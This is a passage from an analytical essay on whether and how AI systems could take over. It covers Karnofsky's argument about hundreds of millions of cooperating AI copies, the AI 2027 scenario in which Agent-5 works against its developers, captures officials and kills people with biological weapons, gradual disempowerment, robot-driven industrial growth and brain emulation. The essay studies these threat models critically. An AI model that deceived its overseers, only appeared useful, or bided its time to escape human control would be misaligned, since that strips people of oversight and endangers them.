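or about 300 million years of work. The computing power that trained the AI could therefore run 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

The total depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. If each needed a hundred times as much as Karnofsky assumes, there would be 3 million copies, roughly the number of people in the US armed forces. Results also grow more slowly than the number of copies. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, describes a company running 300,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher at 50 times human thinking speed, the equivalent of 15 million people. They make progress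 in AI algorithms only about 50 times faster, because they don't have enough computers to test their ideas. Large numbers of AIs would have a bigger advantage in work that needs only thought, such as software or finance, than in work that needs laboratories or mines.

Karnofsky's argument has five premises:

1. An AI can do nearly any job that a person can do remotely.
2. Running an AI costs far less than training it, so many copies can exist.
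3. The AIs have aims that conflict with human interests, and they cooperate to achieve them.
4. They get control of some computers that people can't easily switch off.
5. They can turn money and intellectual work into physical power, through human helpers or through machines.

None of these requires a nanofactory or intelligence far beyond a talented person's. Human helpers can do physical work for the AIs, and Karnofsky expects companies and armies to put AIs in charge of vehicles, robots and drones for ordinary commercial and military reasons.

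AI has come much closer to being able to do any remote job since 2022, though people disagree about how close it is. In January 2026 Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she had disputed a claim that Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5 was already basically as general as a human mind. In September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". Altman sells such models, and a model that is superhuman at many tasks could still fail at others that a takeover would need.

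The argument depends mostly on the premise that the AIs cooperate. Many companies and governments will have AIs, and these might keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that what matters is the total strength of AIs against the total strength of humans, but this is true only if the AIs all take the same side. If half of the 300 million stayed loyal to their owners, humanity would have 150 million AI defenders. Karnofsky says that he is assuming a united revolt and leaves the reasons for it to other posts. His calculation is a good argument that such a revolt could succeed, but it is not an estimate of how likely one is.

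### Killing, ruling and persisting

"Defeat" covers three abilities, and an AI might have some without the others. It might be able to kill nearly everyone, to rule (decide what happens against the wishes of living people), or to persist (run, repair and reproduce itself without human help). For example, smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people without ruling anyone, and a dictator rules people he couldn't live without. Estimates of the risk from AI often don't distinguish between these outcomes. Axios points out that some people who give a probability of "doom" mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

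Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, argues in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out the species would be harder than people suppose. The Existential Risk Observatory's reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, says that an AI could take as long as it liked, because people who had lost control would probably never regain it. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that the difficulty of killing eight billion people makes a takeover unlikely. It also makes an AI's power to rule a more urgent concern than its power to kill, since ruling would come first.

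As Yudkowsky recognised, an AI that killed everyone would lose the people who supply its chips and electricity. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody made new ones, half would be gone in about six and a half years. Electricity would probably fail much sooner. Power stations that burn fuel stop when deliveries do, and although solar panels can last for decades, the equipment that connects them to a data centre needs repair. The AI might last for months or years in a shrinking network, and in that time it would have to rebuild industry with the robots it already had.

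AIs' dependence on humans is the strongest objection to a quick takeover by ordinary means. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra proposes that forecasters watch for the milestone at which this dependence ends, when a population of AIs could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She thinks this is plausible within five to ten years. In a debate published as Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she calls it more likely than not within ten years. Her opponent, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, thinks that pretty unlikely. According to a summary by the news site PulseAugur, he suggests it could take 50 years or more, because robots and self-driving cars have arrived more slowly than people expected.

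Lee's comparison is reasonable, but past robotics had only human engineers working on it. Cotra also mentions easier milestones that might matter sooner, such as a given number of AIs needing fewer people, or needing only people who can follow instructions rather than experts. An AI that could talk an untrained person through repairing a transformer would depend on far fewer specialists.

Until a hostile AI can survive without people, it has to keep them working. The easiest way is to be useful, since companies will maintain a profitable AI without being threatened, but then it has to keep doing what they pay for, or at least appear to. Coercion could also work for a time. Factories in occupied Europe kept producing for Germany during the Second World War, though often slowly and with some sabotage. But an AI that ruled by force could not kill the engineers who kept it running without harming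 itself. It might instead punish a few of them, or threaten people whose work it didn't need.

A patient AI could instead wait until robots can replace its human workers. The delay matters little if the AI expects to last for millions of years, but it gives people time to discover the AI's aims or build a rival.

### A takeover by politics and robots

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each generation of AI to help develop the next. Its researchers find signs that the latest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it, and the story has two endings, depending on the vote. In the hopeful one, the committee votes six to four to slow down, and OpenBrain later shuts Agent-4 down. In the other, it votes six to four to continue.

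| Date in the story | What happens | What the step relies on |
|---|---|---|
| March to September 2027 | AIs take over programming and then AI research | Software and data centres |
| October to December 2027 | The committee keeps Agent-4, which builds Agent-5 to serve its own aims; officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice | Politics and fear of China |
| 2028 | The United States and China bring AI into their armed forces and open special zones for AI-run factories | Politics, human labour, weapons and robots |
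| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty that secretly serves them both | Politics |
| 2030 | The robot economy needs the land people live on, and the AI kills them with biological weapons | Robots and weapons |

No step of the takeover relies on a nanofactory. The nearest things to one are swarms of insect-sized drones and an inedible alga that doubles twice a day, and the plot would be the same without them. The drones can have parts many thousands of times larger than a molecule, so making them wouldn't require mechanosynthesis. The alga appears in a speculative aside about how quickly a robot economy might eventually grow.

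The story assumes an AI far more intelligent than people, but depends on this less than one might expect. Agent-5 gains influence through ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the story would still make sense if the AI were only as persuasive as a typical lobbyist. Agent-5's task is easy, since most of the officials it advises already want to beat China. Alexander explains in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that the arms race leads the US and China to cut corners on safety and to automate despite public objections.

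In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could perhaps attempt a coup by December 2027, but people could still switch it off. A note adds that people are still ahead in physical strength and have nuclear weapons, and that the AI would lose almost nothing by waiting a few years. The AI therefore persuades governments to build robots for it. The new factories depend at first on supplies from the human economy and on human workers, whom the AI directs through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the factories make a million robots a month. If output then doubled every year, they would have made about 30 million by mid-2030. That could plausibly be enough to run an economy that served only AIs, although hundreds of millions of people now work in manufacturing. Robots can work day and night, and such an economy would not have to produce food, clothes or houses, though nobody has worked out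 what it would need.

In this scenario, a nanofactory in 2028 might at most have shortened the wait for robots and brought the deaths forward. It would not have changed who won, because December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they describe *AI 2027* as one of many possible futures and warn that their uncertainty increases sharply after 2026. They have since moved their dates later. A note added in November 2025 explains that when they published, they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. A delay gives people more time to prepare but doesn't affect the logic of the plan. The political steps are more doubtful, since the plan fails if the committee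 votes the other way, if either government keeps AI out of its armed forces, or if the two AIs can't reach a deal that both trust.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that defences would also improve. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that a world able to cure cancer and ageing by 2029 should by 2030 have wearable devices that protect people from new infections. Local workshops could make many more goods, so people would depend less on global supply chains. He admits that his argument about infections doesn't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones. His objection is good if several independent groups control the defences, but much weaker in the world of *AI 2027*, where one AI designs most new technology and would presumably design the protective devices too.

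### Losing control without an attack

A hostile AI has to wait because it needs human industry to keep running. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this kind of dependence protects people much more generally. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work and thought to function. If AI removes that need, they may stop serving people, even if no AI plots against anyone and every AI does what its user asks.

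In the economy, wages provide the protection. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of US output, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. People have money to spend because their work is worth paying for, so firms profit by making what people want. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages fall, and firms that insist on human staff or close human supervision lose business to those that don't. A growing share of output could then go to AIs and the companies that run them.

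Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose human spending and AI-directed spending start out equal, but human spending grows by 3 per cent a year and AI-directed spending by 30. After ten years people would be a third richer, but their share of spending would have fallen from half to about 9 per cent. This relative disempowerment might feel like prosperity. It becomes absolute if AIs then outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that people can no longer afford necessities.

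States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives governments a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments tend to be less answerable to the public because they need its taxes less. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and protected by automated police might need its citizens for very little. Norway has stayed democratic through half a century of oil wealth, which suggests that institutions can survive such a change if they are already strong. But Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs Norwegians to staff its offices and its army.

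The argument about culture is harder to check. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on, and those that ruined their communities tended to disappear with those communities. If AIs could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology might outlast the people it harmed. Kulveit and colleagues' best example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and users' posts about it became training data for later models, and some models from other companies behaved similarly after a little prompting. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading, so this is weak evidence that a culture could persist without people.

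Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't rely on a healthy system to correct a failing one. If a government taxed AI companies to give everybody an income, for example, people would depend on the state for their living when the state no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from AI could also use their money to influence politicians and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same competition would make the process hard to stop even if people noticed it, because a firm or country that holds back loses ground to rivals that don't. This difficulty is serious but not insurmountable, since laws against child labour and treaties against chemical weapons also restrain competitors. The gradual route would take years or decades, during which people could still vote, strike or limit what AIs may own. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of the economy that goes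 to AI separately from wages and profits, which might at least give warning.

Another objection is that human owners would keep control. Shareholders rarely understand how a company works, yet its managers still have to pay them. AI managers might do the same if courts kept enforcing property rights. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners could supervise AIs working at such scale and speed. If owners could, the more likely danger would be a different kind of catastrophe, in which a few very rich people no longer needed anyone else.

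*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technology would keep advancing uninterrupted while people lost influence. AI companies need customers, investors and a functioning electricity grid. Mass unemployment could shrink their sales, and unrest could stop them building data centres before machines could take over the work. Such a breakdown might prevent permanent disempowerment, but it would itself be dangerous. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which small disruptions weaken society until a single critical event causes a catastrophe. Because no one AI or developer would be responsible, its remedies mainly concern how society adopts AI and whether it meets people's basic needs.

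A gradual takeover largely avoids a problem that a violent AI faces, which is driving away workers it still needs. Owners would hand over power stations, chip factories and repair work one at a time, each when machines could do the job more cheaply than people. Nanofactories could speed up the loss of physical jobs, but cheap conventional robots would cause it anyway.

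## Industrial growth by robots that build robots

People could use capable robots to build more robots, along with the mines, factories and power stations that robots depend on. If this made physical production grow faster and faster, the result would be an industrial explosion. Conventional robots could start one without nanotechnology, but some people who study the idea expect nanotechnology to take over eventually. Comparing growth with and without nanotechnology gives a fairly direct measure of what nanofactories would add.

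### From directed workers to nanotechnology

In the best-known outline, Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages of industrial growth: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology.

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to master office work and research before manual work, because people have recorded far more data about how to do them. So at first, AI would direct human workers. A worker might wear a phone so that the AI could watch, listen and give advice. The video and audio would also help it reorganise whole factories.

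Robots would then gradually replace the workers. One factory would make parts for machines that made parts for other machines, and the whole network could build a second network like itself, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

Large machines would eventually reach a limit on how fast they could build. Small machines can process their own mass faster, so engineers would keep shrinking them until they arrived at nanotechnology. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill call this last stage atomically precise manufacturing.

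Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed labour could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replaced the workers.

| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times |
| More people in manual jobs | about 2 times |
| All three together | about 10 times |

The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and people who lost office jobs to AI could take up manual work. The figures for these three effects multiply to 12, which is rounded down.

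Tenfold is probably too high. The gains overlap, because good firms do well partly by employing good workers. Twice as many workers would also need more machines. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses a much smaller gain from better management in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). In the series, a factory more productive than 90 per cent of its industry makes about 50 per cent more than the average factory from the same inputs. Only about a third of the gap between good and bad factories comes from things AI could plausibly supply, such as management and research.

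### A first doubling in about a year

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar make two rough estimates of how long a doubling would take if robots built robots with today's machinery and plentiful AI to control it.

They begin by comparing the value of a factory's equipment with the value of what it makes. A factory worth $1 billion that made $1 billion of new equipment a year could replace itself in a year. They then apply this to the whole of American manufacturing, which they say produced "$2.6bn of value in 2022 using $5.4bn of physical capital". Both figures should be in trillions. Binder puts the equipment and buildings of all American businesses at about $27 trillion, and $5.4 billion would not pay for one leading-edge chip factory. The mistake makes no difference to the ratio:

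5.4 / 2.6 = about 2.1 years

(The note also prints the formula upside down, as output divided by equipment, but its answer of about two years uses the correct ratio.) If new machines started work immediately and helped to make others, growth would compound and the doubling time would be 0.69 × 2.1, or about 1.4 years.

Davidson and Hadshar think better control by AI could cut their two-year figure by a factor of two to four. After allowing for the time needed to build factories, they settle on about a year or less. Their calculation has a large omission, which is the power stations, mines and roads that manufacturers rely on but that belong to other industries. A self-copying economy would have to build those too.

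Their other estimate is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot might do six times as much by working day and night at the pace of a very good worker, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories in weeks, at enormous expense, so they lengthen the estimate to one or two years. They then cut it to about a year, because AI would replace the people who now design and manage production. This method is weaker, as they acknowledge. Wages are high because workers are scarce, and a robot's work would be worth less once robots were plentiful.

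Davidson and Hadshar conclude in their main text that the first doubling might take about a year, but their appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years", so the one-year figure is best read as the faster end of their range.

### Learning by building

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it, a pattern called an experience curve. If robots became twice as easy to make, the same factories could make twice as many, and the growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become twice as easy to make after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. In the data they collected, costs halve after about three doublings in the economy as a whole, and after a fifth of a doubling for computer chips. Their only figure for robots, one doubling, comes from an investment firm that doesn't publish its data.

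Small differences in this number have large effects. Starting from a doubling time of one year, six halvings bring it below a week.

| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Doublings before the doubling time falls below a week | Time taken | Growth in the number of robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 years | 64 times |
| 3 | 18 | 6 years | about 260,000 times |
| 5 | 30 | 10 years | about 1 billion times |

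Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, about a billion times the number built so far. On their figures, even slow learning would cut the robot population's doubling time to days by the time the robots ran out of energy.

The conclusion changes if the whole economy has to grow along with the robots. Five per cent of sunlight is only about 500 times the energy people use now, so energy use could double only nine times. If the growth rate doubled after every three of these doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to about six weeks before the economy reached the limit. If the growth rate doubled after every five, the doubling time would fall only to about three and a half months. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories and infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and hold them back.

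They also use organisms to estimate how fast machines could ever copy themselves. Bacteria double in hours but are very simple. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days in ideal conditions, and rats can double in about six weeks. From this they conclude that robot doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks.

The comparison with rats could make robot growth look either too slow or too fast. Rats didn't evolve to multiply as fast as physics allows, so machines might do better. But a rat population grows this quickly only when it has plenty of food, which plants have already made from sunlight. A robot economy would have to build the equivalent of the plants, as well as steel, chips and many kinds of machine. Animals show that complex things can copy themselves in weeks, but they don't show that an industrial economy could.

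### Adding up the whole economy

Binder's method includes the mines and power stations. Every five years the US government surveys what each industry buys from every other, and publishes the results as input-output tables. The tables record, for example, how much electricity an aluminium smelter uses and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Binder adds data on each industry's equipment and how fast it wears out, and looks for the highest growth rate the system could sustain if it put everything it made back into production:

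x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of every industry's yearly output. Ax is the part that other industries use up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the largest possible g. In an economy with one product, g is the output left over after materials and replacements, divided by the value of the equipment. The doubling time is 0.69/g.

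Binder finds that if labour were free and factories kept their present hours, the growth rate g would be 0.61 a year and output would double in 14 months. The tables for other rich countries give similar results. Growth is much slower today because extra factories would have no workers. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

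Binder then adds costs and delays one at a time. The doubling times below follow from the growth rates in the series.

| Included in the calculation | Factories keep present hours | Round the clock, with normal stoppages | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| More expensive mining and fuel | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
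| Construction delays | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

The cost of robots and computing has surprisingly little effect on the doubling time. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that one server can replace more than a hundred workers, although estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain differ by a factor of 10,000. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time for factories working round the clock would rise from 11 to 18 months.

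The assumption that robots can do every job matters much more. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) says that today's AI is not close to this and that attempts to automate his own work have failed. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. That describes the disagreement fairly but doesn't settle it. Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, and commented that these analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

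Annual doubling also wouldn't begin at once. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of American output now and would make up 17 per cent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double while industry reorganised, and another two to double again.

Wassily Leontief, who invented the method, used it in 1945 to predict American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But he was forecasting five years ahead for an economy much like the one he had measured, while the economy Binder considers would be very different. Binder's and Forethought's estimates both come to about a year, but they are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting that they compare factories with their output.

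Binder thinks industry could grow even faster with existing techniques. Companies could do without offices, make cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to older methods that used more labour and less equipment. Binder estimates that these changes would bring the doubling time to four to eight months. Removing the offices is a safe assumption, but nobody has worked out in detail how flimsy the machines could be.

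### Delays, mines, laws and customers

Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. If equipment could grow at a rate a with no delay, but each new machine starts work a time L after the economy has paid for it, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

With a delay of six months, this gives the following results.

| Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
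|---|---|
| 14 months | 18 months |
| 4 months | 7 months |
| 1 week | about 8 weeks |

Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years to build. Binder points out that the average delay for materials is about half the construction time, because builders don't use them all on the first day. Robots working around the clock could shorten this delay further. But a nanofactory that could make its own mass in an hour would lose most of its advantage if its products sat unused for months because foundations, permits or power lines weren't ready.

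Mining is a smaller obstacle, since it accounts for only about 1 per cent of output. Copper would become harder to extract, but aluminium can replace it in most wiring. Oil is a bigger problem. Binder calculates that building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining reserves, and burning enough coal to replace the oil would wreck the climate. Using solar panels with four hours of battery storage instead would raise the doubling time for factories working round the clock from 11 to 18 months. Even 18 months looks optimistic. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

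Another reader thought advanced computer chips would be the main bottleneck, because the industry is complex and takes years to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to build many more chip factories. But he had not studied the industry in detail, and more money can't always speed up an expansion that depends on a long chain of specialised suppliers.

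Some jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone released from the other 19 could move to the remaining one. Growth would stall much earlier if that task needed skills that few people could learn.

Regulation could stop an industrial explosion only if it covered nearly every country, since any country that allowed robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. Binder concludes that "someone would say yes". This slightly underestimates governments, because a country that permits robots still needs advanced chips, which come from very few places, and the states that control them could refuse to sell. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists regulation and production bottlenecks among nine objections to the idea that AI could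 speed up economic growth about tenfold.

Limited demand might also slow growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Ordinary demand could therefore support three or four doublings. A thousandfold increase would require other sources of demand, such as an arms race, vast numbers of computers or building in space.

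### How fast could energy grow?

Everything an economy builds takes energy, so its growth depends on the energy payback time of new power stations, which is how long they take to produce as much energy as was used to make them. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. If all the panels' energy went into making more panels, their number would take at least 0.69 × 10 days, or about seven days, to double.

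Today's silicon solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them, so doubling their number using only their own energy would take at least eight months. Much of their material helps them survive outdoors for 25 years. In an economy that doubled every few months, making panels last that long would be wasteful, because the economy would soon be so much larger that the old panels would hardly matter.

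Binder has sketched a solar panel that lasts only one year. It is a plastic film, pinned to the ground with steel staples, with two light-absorbing layers that are each half a micrometre thick. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, takes 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts in a sunny place. It would repay its energy in

4,100,000 joules / 40 watts = about 100,000 seconds

or 28 hours. The rest of the system takes longer. With batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the payback time rises to ten days. Binder then includes the energy needed to build the factories, and the delays in processing materials and starting up the plant. The shortest possible doubling time comes to 16 days.

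This depends on several things that don't exist yet. Robots would have to do all the work at almost no cost. Nobody makes this type of light-absorbing layer on a large scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out when the system reached five or six times the world's present energy use, though seawater could supply more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. Binder also used an AI model to help estimate how little material the factories would need. The design is a plausible sketch of what engineers might achieve, and experience could change its figures a good deal.

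The sixteen-day limit also applies only to energy. Binder finds that with current technology, including fossil fuels, free energy would shorten the whole economy's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Robots and chips have longer supply chains, which nobody has shown could double in weeks.

Nanotechnology would face many of the same limits. It would still have to store energy overnight and carry it over long distances, so its doubling time would still be weeks. Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days if nanotechnology could do everything close to the panels. But nanofactories might waste more energy than ordinary ones. On Phoenix's estimate of 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, a nanofactory would use about 17 times as much energy as Binder's process to make the same panel, and the panel would take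 three weeks to generate that much energy. To grow faster than conventional solar power, nanofactories would have to be far more efficient than Phoenix expected, or make much thinner panels.

### Ten years or ten weeks

A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), which is ten years at one doubling a year or ten weeks at one a week. Binder expects roughly one doubling a year from today's methods. Doubling every week would probably require nanotechnology or something close to it.

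The doubling time matters most to rivals. A three-month lead gives a country about 19 per cent more industry than its competitor if output doubles every year, and about 8,000 times as much if it doubles every week, unless the leader runs out of energy first. Ten doublings take ten years at the slower rate, which is long enough for governments to hold elections, negotiate treaties and correct mistakes. At the faster rate they take ten weeks, and governments may not agree on what is happening in that time.

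Slower growth could still give one side a decisive advantage. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an economy twice the size of its rival's might gain the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The comparison is loose, because an economy can double by building more of the same machines rather than better ones. But if they are even partly right, a one-year lead could be enough for dominance when economies double every year, even without nanofactories.

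The speed of growth would hardly affect the final size of the economy, since both kinds of growth run into the same limits on energy. Nanotechnology that arrived late would also have little left to speed up. If the economy had room for nine doublings and conventional robots had already completed five in five years, nanofactories could complete the last four in four weeks instead of four years. By the time nanofactories arrived, whoever controlled the robots would probably control most of the world's industry.

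A smaller rival with nanofactories might upset this. An economy one thirty-second the size of the leader's could catch up in about five weeks if its output doubled weekly and it had enough energy. AI might also develop nanotechnology before conventional robots had spread far. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this, but nobody has yet done the kind of study Epoch proposed to estimate how likely it is.

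In most versions, though, AI makes a larger difference than nanotechnology. If physical output doubled every 30 years, as it might without full automation, a thousandfold increase would take 300 years. AI and ordinary robots could cut this to ten years. Nanotechnology could then remove most of those ten, which would matter to people alive at the time but is a small part of the total saving. This result depends on automating physical work. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would greatly raise growth by itself, whereas automating research might not.

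This fits Drexler's judgement in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (2024) that physical technologies are secondary to AI. He holds this view because AI expands what he calls "general implementation capacity", the ability to design, build, deploy and adapt complex systems on a large scale, while nanofactories would expand only part of it.

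## Digital minds on conventional and on nanotechnological computers

An economy run by robots would need a lot of computing, and some of its programs might count as minds. If computers can support minds, the number of digital minds could grow as fast as factories can make chips, and most of the thinking in the long-run future might happen on machines. People who expected MNT often thought it would supply both the computers and the tools for copying human brains onto them.

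Engineers could create a digital mind without a brain scan by training an AI system. They start with a network of random numbers and adjust the numbers until the system performs well. Companies already do this on a huge scale, although people disagree about whether any of the resulting systems has a mind.

The alternative is whole brain emulation, in which researchers scan a brain and build a working model of it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces a brain's internal workings, from a simulation, which only matches its behaviour. The report's example of a simulation is an AI system trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, the system would probably invent a memory, whereas a true emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

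### Scanning a brain from inside or slice by slice

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil proposed sending billions of blood-cell-sized robots through the brain's capillaries to scan it from inside. The person would stay alive, which no other method allows at the necessary level of detail. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a scan has to show features about 5 nanometres across. Magnetic resonance imaging can't resolve features smaller than about 8 micrometres in living tissue, because water molecules drift during the measurement. The brain also moves with every heartbeat, by 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres in cats.

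Freitas has sketched a fibre network that would carry the robots' data out of the head at 10¹⁸ bits a second. It would take up 30 cubic centimetres, equal to about 41 per cent of the brain's normal blood volume, so it might block blood flow. A much smaller network might be enough to record the brain's activity. Measuring 86 billion neurons 200 times a second, at ten bits per measurement, would use less than a five-thousandth of the network's capacity. The robots are harder to assess, because nobody knows how they would affect living tissue.

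Sandberg and Bostrom expected the first successful scans to destroy the brain. Technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into slices 50 nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software would then trace every neuron from slice to slice and find the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another.

They estimated that 1,000 cutting machines, each working ten times as fast as the best of 2008, could slice a human brain in three and a half years. The slices would contain about 1.1 × 10²¹ picture elements, of which perhaps a tenth would need the sharpest imaging. With 1,000 microscopes, each using 1,000 electron beams that record a million elements a second, the imaging would take

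1.1 × 10²⁰ / 10¹² = 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds

or about three and a half years. The project would be enormous, but it would use only larger and faster versions of existing machines.

MNT could also be used to scan a preserved brain by taking it apart. In 1994 Merkle proposed dividing the brain into 3.2 × 10¹⁵ tiny cubes and giving each to a device that would spend three years recording the position of every atom in it. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this would probably need more complex technology than building things atom by atom, because a factory's tools handle a few chosen molecules, whereas a disassembler would have to recognise and remove whatever it found. MNT would therefore be a difficult substitute for microscopes, which can also be used for scans that destroy the brain.

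### Where brain mapping stands

Researchers have made complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, only for small animals. They have made roughly ten connectomes of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and have also mapped the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000. The largest detailed map of mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest mapped human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

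In 2023 Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimated that imaging a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million and checking it by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes three advances that could cut the total to about $100 million. A gel can swell brain tissue to 20 times its normal width, which makes synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes. Combinations of proteins can give each neuron its own colour code. Google's PATHFINDER software, released in 2025, reduces the human checking about eightyfold, which by itself would bring that cost down to roughly $90–260 million.

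A human brain is more than a thousand times larger. Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion with today's equipment, and later ones tens of billions. He expects costs to fall, and guesses that a first human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, though he says it could cost ten times as much and arrive 20 to 50 years later. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2008 that emulation might be possible before mid-century, so the expected date has hardly moved in 18 years.

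A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection works or when each neuron fires. Researchers can learn this by recording living brains, but no one has recorded 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once. The best recordings of *C. elegans* cover about half its neurons for a few minutes. In mice, researchers can record about a million of the 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep recordings of large brains incomplete for the foreseeable future. They want researchers to learn in flies and fish how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour and then apply the rules to larger brains, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

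Kurzweil's robots would help most here, because they could record neurons directly from beside them. If structure doesn't predict behaviour well, emulating a particular person might well require something like MNT. Without it, the first emulations would probably combine data from many brains. Schons expects these to be generic human minds, without any particular person's memories or personality.

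Existing brain models fall far short of a real brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of natural speed. They estimated the wiring from a coarse scan of one researcher's brain, so the model had almost none of a real brain's detailed connections. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, when the true number is five to ten times higher. A fruit fly model from Berkeley used the real wiring and correctly predicted how neurons respond to sugar, but its makers kept most of its simulated neurons inactive.

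The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* and Schons both say that a full fly or zebrafish emulation could be three to eight years away. These should count as one forecast, because Schons and the Institute's Anton Arkhipov worked on the same 2025 study. The forecast is still near enough to provide a useful test. If a complete fly connectome and plenty of recordings don't produce a virtual fly that behaves like a fly, estimates for human emulation should move much later.

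### How many minds could one data centre run?

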